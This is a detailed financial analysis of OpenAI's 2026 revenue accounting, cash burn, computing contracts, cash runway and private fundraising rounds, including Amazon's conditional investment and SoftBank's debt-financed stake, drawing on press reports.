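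Comparing OpenAI's finances with Anthropic's is complicated because the two companies count sales through cloud companies such as Amazon differently. Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and its partner's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue. Reuters calculated that Anthropic's partners keep about 16 percent. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic therefore records $100 of revenue and about $16 of costs, while OpenAI's method would record about $84 of revenue and the same profit.

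Counting OpenAI's sales in Anthropic's way would raise its revenue, but hardly by $20 billion if its partners took similar cuts. With a 16 percent cut, an increase that large would require $125 billion a year of sales through partners. To reach that figure, the investor would also have had to add sales from which OpenAI earns little or nothing, possibly Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its own cloud customers. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of those sales around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, though August's $40 billion still included that income, Dina reports. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the figures found they lacked the information to do so accurately.

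Sources disagree about where the $70 billion figure came from, but the Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) and Landymore both treat it as settled that it came from OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrects the earlier Axios figure without blaming OpenAI in the headline, which is safer. OpenAI does deserve some criticism even if an investor made the error. According to The Information, it did not dispute the higher figure, so the $20 billion overstatement stood for nine days while the company was asking investors for money.

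The day after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. This December forecast uses the same $70 billion figure as the earlier estimate for September.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's expectation of about $35 billion in revenue for all of 2026, which 董 also cites from Bloomberg. After earning $22.4 billion in nine months, OpenAI would need $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, which is September's rate with almost no growth. If annualized revenue rose steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion, the quarter would bring in about $15 billion and the year more than $37 billion. Perhaps OpenAI was being cautious about the year, or expected most of the growth in December. In September, Bloomberg's figure for the year had been about $40 billion, according to Gizmodo.

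Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that he accepts either way of counting partner sales if a company sticks to it. He thinks the focus on annualized revenue is a mistake and would rather ask how much these companies need to sell to cover their spending.

### How much growth would close the gap

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) points out that OpenAI's adjusted loss rose by $0.8 billion between the second and third quarters, even though it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The loss grew because costs started from a much higher level than revenue. Revenue grew by 49 percent from $6.7 billion, adding $3.3 billion, while costs excluding stock-based compensation grew by 24 percent, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, adding $4.1 billion.

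The loss per dollar of revenue shrinks whenever revenue grows faster than costs in percentage terms. The loss in dollars shrinks only if

revenue growth > cost growth × (costs ÷ revenue).

In the second quarter, adjusted costs were 2.5 times revenue. With costs growing at 24 percent, revenue had to grow by 61 percent to keep the loss from rising. By the third quarter the ratio had fallen to 2.1, so revenue would have to grow by about 51 percent to offset the same cost growth. OpenAI was therefore close to reducing its quarterly loss, if it could keep up its summer pace.

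If both growth rates continued, the adjusted loss would peak at about $11 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and almost disappear by the third quarter of 2027. But by then OpenAI would have to sell $50 billion of services a quarter, five times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI itself has indicated that it will not make a profit until the end of the decade, according to The Next Web. If the growth rates of the second quarter returned, with revenue up 18 percent and adjusted costs up about a third, the loss would keep growing.

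Freezing costs would help much sooner, but OpenAI shows no sign of doing so. At the third quarter's rate, its total costs, including stock-based compensation, are $94 billion a year. That is still $24 billion more than the $70 billion of annualized revenue OpenAI expects by the end of December.

In February, OpenAI forecast to investors that its revenue would reach about $280 billion in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Reaching that from $35 billion in 2026 would require growth of 68 percent a year for four years. That would be extraordinary for a company of its size, but slower than OpenAI's growth so far. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that its annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026.

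Keeping costs low enough to break even looks harder. If costs in the fourth quarter of 2026 are the same as in the third, the year's total will be about $81 billion. From there, costs can grow by at most 36 percent a year if OpenAI is to break even at $280 billion in 2030. Quarterly costs grew by 57 percent in the six months between the first and third quarters of 2026, and the company has already signed long contracts for much of the computing it will use.

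## How fast OpenAI uses cash and what its computing contracts require

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which appeared on 1 December and cites people familiar with the company's finances. In February, OpenAI had expected to burn about $25 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控* (2026). Its operating loss for 2026 will probably be close to $49 billion, which is similar to the cash burn, whereas in 2025 the burn was less than half the loss.

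### From the operating loss to cash burn

An analyst calculates cash burn from the loss by subtracting stock-based pay and depreciation, which use no cash, and adding equipment purchases and prepayments. If OpenAI pays a supplier in December for computing it will use in March, it records the cost in the year after it spends the cash.

Unpaid bills work the other way, since they lower the burn until OpenAI pays them. Customers who pay for a whole year in advance also lower the burn for a while, since OpenAI has their money before it can count it as revenue. Put together:

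cash burn = operating loss − share pay − depreciation + equipment purchases + prepayments to suppliers − increase in unpaid bills − increase in customers' prepayments

Most definitions also subtract the interest a company earns on its cash. OpenAI has not published its own definition.

Only some of these items are known for OpenAI. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from shareholder documents described in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The figures for the rest of the year are estimates, which assume that the $45 billion forecast is right and that fourth-quarter loss and share-based pay match those in the third quarter.

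| Billions of dollars, 2026 | January to March | April to December (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 39.3 |
| Share pay | −2.3 | −7.4 |
| Everything else, net | −3.3 | +9.4 |
| Cash burn | 3.7 | 41.3 |

"Everything else" covers depreciation, equipment, prepayments, unpaid bills and interest. Only equipment has a published figure. OpenAI spent just $46 million on it in the first quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). A company that owns so little equipment probably has little depreciation either, so most of the $3.3 billion was presumably unpaid bills and advance payments from customers.

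From April this reverses, and OpenAI seems to have paid out about $9 billion more than its costs explain, which means it was buying equipment, paying suppliers in advance or settling old bills. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, attributes the cash drain mainly to computing purchases and hardware, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. Engineers' work on a chip is a research cost, so it increases the loss and the burn equally. Only purchases such as finished chips or factory tooling could push the burn above the loss, and none of the reports gives an amount for them.

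In 2025 OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash, against an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Cash burn that year and in early 2026 was probably low partly because OpenAI still owed money to Microsoft and other suppliers. If so, some of the cash burned since then paid for computing that OpenAI had used earlier, and the business has deteriorated less suddenly than the jump in quarterly cash burn from $3.7 billion to almost $14 billion suggests.

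### Revenue plus burn

OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Adding cash burn to revenue gives roughly how much cash OpenAI spends.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
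| Revenue | 13 | 35 | 105 |
| Cash burn | 8 | 45 | 40 |
| Implied cash spending | 21 | 80 | 145 |

This calculation assumes that OpenAI collects its revenue in the year it books it. Some customers pay early and others pay late, and these differences partly cancel out. If business customers supply half the revenue and pay six weeks after using the service, then at about $4.2 billion of revenue a month, OpenAI would end 2026 with roughly $3 billion still to collect. It would also have collected some of 2025's revenue during 2026, so the spending estimate would fall from $80 billion to perhaps $78 billion.

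OpenAI looks likely to meet its revenue forecast for 2026. It still needs $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, and sales at September's rate would bring in almost that much. Yang reports that the company expects nearly $13 billion for the quarter, which would bring the year's total to a little over $35 billion.

The 2027 forecast of $105 billion is much more demanding. If revenue reaches $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would then have to grow about 30 percent in every quarter of 2027 to meet the forecast, reaching about $37 billion in the last quarter. A $13 billion fourth quarter would itself require 30 percent growth, so the company is assuming that this rate continues for another year. If revenue instead grew 18 percent a quarter, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, the total for 2027 would be $80 billion.

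A shortfall of that size would greatly increase OpenAI's cash burn, which is the difference between two much larger numbers, spending and revenue. If revenue were $80 billion and spending stayed at $145 billion, OpenAI would burn $65 billion in 2027, over 60 percent more than it forecasts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, slightly less than the $9 billion it had forecast, according to telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*. Its forecasts for single years have changed a great deal since then.

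| Year | Earlier forecast of burn | Result or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| 2026 | $25 billion, in February and still in June | $45 billion |
| 2027 | $57 billion, in June | $40 billion |

OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 is above forecast because of higher spending. By 杨's account, revenue is running about 16 percent above an earlier forecast, which puts that forecast at roughly $30 billion. If it dates from about the same time as the $25 billion burn forecast, OpenAI planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026 and will spend $80 billion. On those figures, spending is about $25 billion over plan and revenue about $5 billion over, which adds about $20 billion to the burn.

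OpenAI made most of this change in the second half of the year. In mid-June it was still forecasting $25 billion, according to 龙, and its first-quarter burn multiplied by four was only $15 billion.

The 2027 forecast fell by almost as much as the 2026 forecast rose. In June OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion over the two years, and now it expects to burn $85 billion. It may have brought some payments forward, for example by paying deposits in 2026 on computing it had meant to buy in 2027. It may also have raised its 2027 revenue forecast enough to cover extra spending. That would be riskier, because most of the 2026 money is already spent and the 2027 revenue has yet to arrive. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*, notes that OpenAI once projected a $45 billion burn for 2028, so it now expects to reach that level two years early.

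In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, down from $305 billion in a May projection, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Reuters could not immediately verify the July figure, according to Dey (2026) in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

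If the July total still holds, the $85 billion now forecast for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. Cash burn would then fall slightly in 2027 before rising again. But the two forecasts are five months apart, and OpenAI may have revised the later years as well.

### What the computing contracts require

OpenAI mostly rents its computing. Dina reports that at the end of March it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, but had promised to buy about $665 billion of computing and other services. Most of that does not appear on its balance sheet, because companies generally record what they owe for a service only once the supplier has provided it. The suppliers include Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and ventures such as Stargate, the data centre project OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in 2025.

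Renting computing capacity lets OpenAI spread out a cost that it could not pay at once. Its executives have estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity, which uses about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, costs around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. That is more than OpenAI's cash burn for 2026. When a partner builds the data centre, the partner borrows the money to do so, and OpenAI then pays for the capacity over several years, including the partner's interest and profit. By late 2025 SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had already borrowed $30 billion for such work, according to a *Financial Times* breakdown that Fortune (2025) relayed.

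Payments usually start when the capacity is ready, which can be years after the announcement. SB Energy, a SoftBank developer that is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reports a backlog of about $439 billion. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it expects to count only about $1 billion of that as revenue within 24 months, so nearly all of the money would arrive after the autumn of 2028. SB Energy calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". A late opening would also postpone OpenAI's payments, but leave it without the computing it had counted on.

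Some suppliers had agreed to defer payments that OpenAI owed or would soon owe. In January, bankers seeking work from OpenAI told the capital markets publication IFR that more than $80 billion of deferred commitments would fall due in 2026, including some under a $250 billion agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI said the banks' estimates "aren't accurate", according to IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026).

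The later figures support OpenAI on this point. Its total cash spending in 2026, including salaries and marketing, comes to about $80 billion, so it cannot have paid suppliers more than that. Either the banks overestimated the bills or the suppliers agreed again to wait for payment. The banks were right, however, that payments would rise sharply during the year.

It is unclear how much of the $665 billion OpenAI could cancel. 龙 argues that OpenAI will have to pay whether or not demand for AI grows as expected. In company accounts, a purchase commitment usually means an enforceable promise to buy a minimum amount. Some data centre contracts are "take or pay", meaning the customer must pay even if it doesn't use the machines. But in a January post quoted by IFR, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, wrote that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals" and that the contracts were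 flexible about suppliers and types of hardware.

Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI may be firmly committed to each stage of capacity it has ordered but free to choose whether to order the next one. It has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much is committed, how much is optional, or what it would cost to end them early.

IFR expected renegotiation to be difficult because investors had already criticized some suppliers for depending so heavily on OpenAI, and some of Oracle's bondholders had sued. But that dependence could help OpenAI, because a supplier with a half-finished data centre and no other customer as large might prefer a later payment to a default.

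### Why the totals differ

Press reports give at least six totals for OpenAI's computing plans, ranging from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. The totals cover different periods and include different types of commitments.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | About eight years from 2025 | Everything OpenAI said it had committed to spend on infrastructure |
| $1.15 trillion | 2025 to 2035 | Announced deals with seven suppliers |
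| $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Planned spending on computing and infrastructure, from the July presentation |
| $750 billion | To 2030 | Expected cost of computing agreements, from a forecast earlier in 2026 |
| $665 billion | To 2030 | Purchase commitments, mostly for computing |
| $600 billion | To 2030 | The computing target OpenAI gave investors in February 2026 |

The $1.15 trillion total combines two types of deal. Four cloud companies account for $610 billion: Oracle with $300 billion, Microsoft with $250 billion, Amazon with $38 billion and CoreWeave with $22 billion. The chip companies Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD account for the other $540 billion. Those three deals were plans to install gigawatts of capacity in stages, and much of their dollar value comes from multiplying the gigawatts by an estimated price. Nvidia's began as a letter of intent, which is weaker than a contract.

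The cloud deals alone come close to the $665 billion of purchase commitments that OpenAI reportedly had with cloud suppliers at the end of 2025. So the binding part of the $1.15 trillion is probably the cloud contracts, and most of the chip deals had probably not become binding orders by then. The match is not exact, because some of the cloud spending may fall after 2030 and OpenAI also has smaller suppliers.

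Much of the remaining difference arises because the $600 billion target stops at 2030, while the announced deals run to 2035 and their payments are largest towards the end of the decade. OpenAI could therefore keep every contract it had announced and still spend only about half of the $1.15 trillion by 2030. The earlier $1.4 trillion total and the $600 billion target also cover different periods, so the gap between them is not a straightforward $800 billion reduction, as telecomlive presents it. A lower target does not cancel a contract, and the February target was slightly below what OpenAI had already promised to buy.

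By July the plan had grown again, to $856 billion, 43 percent above the February target. Stan cautions that the July figure includes infrastructure as well as computing, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition. She says spending could rise while cash burn fell because partners pay for much of the construction. Higher expected revenue could also explain it, since OpenAI raised its forecast for 2030 revenue from about $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July.

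The July presentation forecasts about $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. Adding the $278 billion cash burn gives about $1.12 trillion of spending, which would cover $856 billion of computing and leave about $260 billion for everything else. The plan is therefore feasible even if OpenAI pays for all the computing itself, provided it earns the forecast revenue.

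Most of that spending would come after 2027. OpenAI's total cash spending for 2026 and 2027 is about $225 billion. Even if all of that went to computing, the company would still have to spend $631 billion from 2028 to 2030 under the July plan. That averages $210 billion a year, or six times its 2026 revenue.

These totals overlap, so adding any of them together would be a mistake. For example, chips from one deal may go into a data centre whose rent another deal already includes. Suppliers' own figures can also be misleading. Oracle reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August, but that covers all its customers, and its closeness to OpenAI's $665 billion of commitments is a coincidence.

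### How long the cash would last

A company's runway is the time until its money runs out if it raises no more:

runway = cash ÷ burn per year

OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 信報's *AI丨OpenAI據報預計今年燒錢速度加快至450億美元* (2026). At the 2026 burn rate of $45 billion a year, $100 billion would last 2.2 years, until about the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because the burn changes from year to year.

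A better estimate starts with the cash left after the fourth quarter. OpenAI expects to burn $41.3 billion from April to December. If it burns that money at an even rate, it will use about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and have $86 billion left at the end of the year. The real figure may be a few billion lower because spending sped up in the second half. The table starts from $86 billion and includes no new money from investors or lenders.

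| Assumption | Burn per year | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Burn stays at the 2027 forecast | $40 billion | February 2029 |
| Burn follows the forecast in 2027, then the average left over from the July total | $40 billion, then $64 billion | September 2028 |
| 2027 revenue is $80 billion and spending falls by 61 cents for each missing dollar | $50 billion | September 2028 |
| 2027 revenue is $80 billion and spending does not fall | $65 billion | April 2028 |
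| Revenue stays at September 2026's rate of $50 billion a year and spending does not fall | $95 billion | November 2027 |

The last three rows assume that the 2027 burn continues into 2028. The 61 cents is what OpenAI spent to deliver a dollar's worth of service in the first quarter of 2026. It would save that much only if it could stop paying for computing that customers no longer needed, and firm contracts would keep it paying for some of that computing. The result of a weak year would probably lie between the third and fourth rows. The last row is an extreme case, because OpenAI would surely cut research and marketing long before the end of a year without growth.

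According to a September report, OpenAI could use up the money from its March fundraising as early as 2028, which fits the three middle rows. At a burn of $40 billion a year, every additional $10 billion raised would delay the dates by three months.

OpenAI could not safely wait until this cash was nearly gone to raise more. US accounting rules require a company's managers to consider whether it can pay its bills for a year after it issues its accounts, and to disclose any substantial doubt. A company that expected to run out of cash in April 2028, and had no reliable plan to raise more, would face that question in accounts it issued from April 2027 onwards. That date is in the middle of the period when OpenAI now hopes to list. On its own forecasts, OpenAI would still have about $66 billion at the end of June 2027 and would not face the question until early 2028.

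## How private investors and lenders fund the gap

A company that spends more than it earns can stay private as long as investors will buy its new shares. OpenAI sold shares in three large rounds between October 2024 and March 2026, and the price rose steeply each time, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

| Round | Raised or promised | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
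|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |

In March 2026, investors promised OpenAI three times as much as a year earlier, for almost the same share of the company. On those terms, OpenAI had little need to raise money on the stock market. The sum was larger than the $85 billion that Quartz says the rocket company SpaceX raised in its June listing.

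When a company's valuation falls, it has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026. To raise that much, a company would have to sell 3.5 percent of itself at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and 8.3 percent at $500 billion. Investors may also hold back if they expect the price to keep falling, and staff may want more of their pay in cash. Listed companies face the same problems, but they can sell shares to anyone with a brokerage account. A private company depends on a much smaller group of large investors, some of whom already own as much of it as they want.

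Investors can also attach conditions to the money they promise, as Amazon did in March. An investor that borrows to buy shares, as SoftBank did, may have to repay the loan before selling them.

### The March 2026 round

OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that it had closed the round with $122 billion of committed capital. Three companies had agreed by late February to provide $110 billion of that, according to the technology site GeekWire: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chip maker Nvidia. The other $12 billion came from Microsoft and about two dozen investment firms, and apparently included the $3 billion or more that individuals invested through their banks.

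OpenAI received well under half of the money at once.

| Billions of dollars | Promised | Paid by 1 April | Paid or due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50 | 15 | 13.7 by the end of June, 21.3 in July |
| SoftBank | 30 | 10 | 10 on 1 July, 10 due on 1 October |
| Nvidia | 30 | 10, if the instalments were equal | 20 during the year |
| Everyone else | 12 | 12, if they all paid at closing | |
| Total | 122 | up to 47 | at least 75 |

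SoftBank's instalments had fixed dates and only the usual closing conditions, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). They did not depend on a listing, although one could have brought the second and third forward. Nvidia also planned to pay in three instalments, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which cites The Information. The exact dates of Nvidia's payments are not public.

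After investing the first $15 billion, Amazon could buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but it had to buy them only if OpenAI met certain milestones or went public. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes these terms from Amazon's quarterly report. So 29 percent of the $122 billion depended on events that might never happen, and Amazon's obligation was due to expire at the end of 2028.

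According to GeekWire's reading of the agreement, OpenAI could have collected the money without completing an IPO. Once OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft and notified Amazon, Amazon would have had to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public S-1, whichever ended later. The June 2026 draft was therefore not enough by itself, because OpenAI has still not published an S-1. In its quarterly report, Amazon gives a later condition, the completion of an offering, but that is a summary of the full contract.

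Amazon blacked out the milestones in its public filing. The Information's sources said one was artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. GeekWire doubts this, because Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But a deal could require a payment when AGI is reached without ending at that point.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July, in the amounts listed in 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. OpenAI had still neither listed nor met the technical milestone, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Sources told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered suing over the Amazon deal.

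The contract had already fixed the number of shares and the total price, so Amazon could have waited to pay. It probably paid early for commercial reasons. OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion contract, and to use Amazon's own AI chips. OpenAI has therefore promised to return much of Amazon's investment, which would cover the first four years of the new contract at an average of $12.5 billion a year.

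The early payment also removed a reason to list in 2026. Amazon made its last payments about a month after the first reports that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and about six weeks before Altman ruled out an IPO that year. If Amazon had kept the $35 billion, OpenAI would have had about $65 billion at the end of September instead of $100 billion. At the 2026 rate of cash burn, that would have lasted about 17 months instead of 27. An IPO would then have brought in Amazon's $35 billion as well as the new shareholders' money, so OpenAI would have had much more to lose by waiting.

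OpenAI also seems to have received most of the remaining money. It burned roughly $31 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still had more than $100 billion at the end of September. If it had received only the first $47 billion, it would have had to start the year with about $84 billion.

### The autumn 2026 round

OpenAI went back to private investors within days of Altman's September interview. It first discussed a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. By the end of the month it was asking for at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion.

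Some investors objected to that price, and by 22 October OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, though it still hoped to raise up to $30 billion. Dina, citing CNBC, reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and that OpenAI wanted the deal signed by the end of the following week. OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity in the UAE, so the UAE investors, like Amazon in March, may have wanted OpenAI as a customer as well as an investment.

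Share prices then fell. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology companies, had closed at a record on 6 October. Technology shares dropped two days later, partly because of OpenAI's disputed revenue figure, and the worst falls came at the end of the month. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 12 percent on 29 October after publishing its results. The Nasdaq fell 2.9 percent the next day, to 7.8 percent below its record. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, attributes the slide to doubts about whether data centres and chips would earn back their cost. Several large technology companies had also announced lower capital spending than analysts expected, which is bad news for their equipment suppliers.

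Friday 30 October was also OpenAI's deadline. Citing the *Financial Times*, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors reduced their commitments that week and OpenAI cut its funding target to about $20 billion. UAE investors, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers. The American investment firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part, and wealthy individuals would be able to buy later at the same valuation.

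The market's fall explains OpenAI's smaller fundraising target better than its lower valuation. OpenAI had already given up on a $1.4 trillion valuation a week before the sharpest falls, possibly because investors thought it was too high. Still, a falling market makes private shares harder to sell, because the same funds can buy shares in listed AI companies for less than a week before and sell them whenever they want. OpenAI had hoped to finish raising money before its rival Anthropic listed, because the two companies were approaching many of the same investors.

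Investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic's listing was then less than two weeks away.

On 1 December the total was still about $11 billion. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of its wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. This is one adviser's experience, but OpenAI was again counting on individuals, who had put more than $3 billion into the March round.

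### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

CNBC's sources describe the $1.25 trillion valuation as pre-money, but HedgeCo.Net writes that the *Financial Times* called it post-money.

The $1.25 trillion valuation is more likely to be pre-money. September's $1.4 trillion valuation was pre-money, and Bloomberg described the change as a $150 billion cut, which makes sense only if both figures are pre-money. The *Financial Times* saw documents about the round, so its version deserves some weight, but it comes second-hand through HedgeCo.Net.

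The pre-money and post-money valuations differ little because the round is small relative to the company's value. If OpenAI raises $20 billion and $1.25 trillion is the post-money figure, the pre-money valuation is $1.23 trillion, or 1.6 percent less.

Investors who bought shares in March have a paper gain of 47 percent if the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money and 44 percent if it is post-money, or slightly less if OpenAI has given its staff many new shares since. These percentages come from dividing the new pre-money valuation by March's post-money valuation of $852 billion, since both cover the shares that existed after the March round. Comparing the two pre-money figures, $730 billion and $1.25 trillion, gives an increase of 71 percent, but part of that is the $122 billion that investors added in March.

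### Trouble raising money, or an optional bridge

According to CNBC, OpenAI presented the round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. A bridge is financing that funds a company until a larger deal. By this account, OpenAI had enough money for about two years and was selling a few more shares because the price was good.

Several facts suggest that OpenAI did not urgently need the cash. The $11 billion covers only three months of cash burn, so whether the round reached $20 billion or $30 billion made little difference to how long OpenAI could last. The final valuation was slightly above the $1.2 trillion mentioned when talks began. When demand fell short in late October, OpenAI accepted less money at the same valuation, whereas a company in urgent need of cash would have lowered the valuation until the round filled.

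However, OpenAI kept trying to sell after buyers lost interest, when a seller merely taking advantage of a good price could have stopped. It cut the price by 11 percent and the target by a third, but a month after the deadline it had sold only 55 percent of the smaller amount. It extended the deadline and, if the adviser is right, pressed existing shareholders to buy. It was also strengthening its finances in case the 2027 listing slipped, which gave it a reason to want the money.

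"Opportunistic" was a fair description in September but no longer was by December. OpenAI was in no danger of running out of cash, but it had trouble finding buyers at a $1.25 trillion valuation, which matters more for the IPO than for its cash position.

The $11 billion bought less than 1 percent of OpenAI. A few investors who are especially keen, or who expect to sell computing capacity to the company, can support the price of so small a stake, but a large IPO needs far more buyers. Anthropic's listing raised more than nine times that $11 billion.

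OpenAI also had less freedom to cut the price after 6 November, because anyone who had just invested at a $1.25 trillion valuation would have objected to later investors in the same round paying less. It could still list at a lower valuation, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to unless the mood about AI improved. A listing at $1 trillion, the lowest valuation Altman was reportedly willing to accept in June, would leave the autumn investors with a loss of about 20 percent and those who bought in March with a gain of about 17 percent. Some private investors negotiate for extra shares if a company lists below the price they paid. The terms of OpenAI's autumn round are not public, but if they include this protection, older shareholders would bear part of the loss.

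### SoftBank's borrowed stake

SoftBank has had the most trouble of OpenAI's large investors because it borrowed much of the money for its stake. It had invested $34.6 billion before 2026, and the March round was to bring its total to $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent of the company.

To pay for the new shares, SoftBank arranged a loan of up to $40 billion from five banks on 27 March. The loan requires no collateral and must be repaid by 25 March 2027 (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank borrowed $10 billion of it for the April instalment (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another $10 billion on 1 July for the next one (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). By September it had drawn $30 billion in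 all. The other $10 billion was presumably for general corporate purposes, which the agreement also allowed.

That loan was outstanding when the first reports of OpenAI's delay appeared in June, and SoftBank's shares fell by 12 to 13 percent the next day. A listing would have made it easier for SoftBank to borrow against its OpenAI shares, because banks lend more readily against shares that have a market price. SoftBank would have had to wait longer to sell the shares and repay the banks, so a plan to do that doesn't really explain the fall. With the usual 180-day lock-up, it could have sold before 25 March 2027 only if OpenAI had listed by 26 September 2026, near the very start of the window OpenAI was considering.

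SoftBank found out how much that mattered when it tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The talks stalled, and it had to reopen them with an offer to guarantee the loan itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. Such a margin loan normally lets the lender demand more collateral, or early repayment, when the shares lose value. That is hard to enforce for shares that change hands only occasionally and in private. At the March valuation SoftBank's stake was worth about $100 billion on paper, ten times the loan, and the banks still wanted the guarantee. (SoftBank may have offered only some of the shares as collateral.)

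In early September, SoftBank announced that it would repay the remaining balance of $25.9 billion on 15 September, more than six months before the March 2027 deadline (SoftBank Group, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026). It largely replaced the old debt with new debt. About 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, and its recent borrowing also included the $10 billion margin loan (Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026). A filing on 24 September showed that it had also issued $11.1 billion of bonds in dollars and euros (KSL, *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*).

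Together these come to about $33 billion. SoftBank needed about $36 billion for the bridge loan and the OpenAI instalment due on 1 October. It had therefore refinanced most of the debt, which delayed repayment but did not much reduce what it owed. The two-year loan falls due around September 2028, so a lock-up would have time to expire even if OpenAI listed as late as March 2028. The postponement to the first half of 2027 therefore threatens SoftBank much less than it appeared to in June.

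SoftBank's shares again fell by as much as 13 percent on 14 September, the Monday after Altman's interview. The delay to OpenAI's listing was probably only part of the reason, because AI shares in general were falling that day as several industry leaders called for slower development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*.

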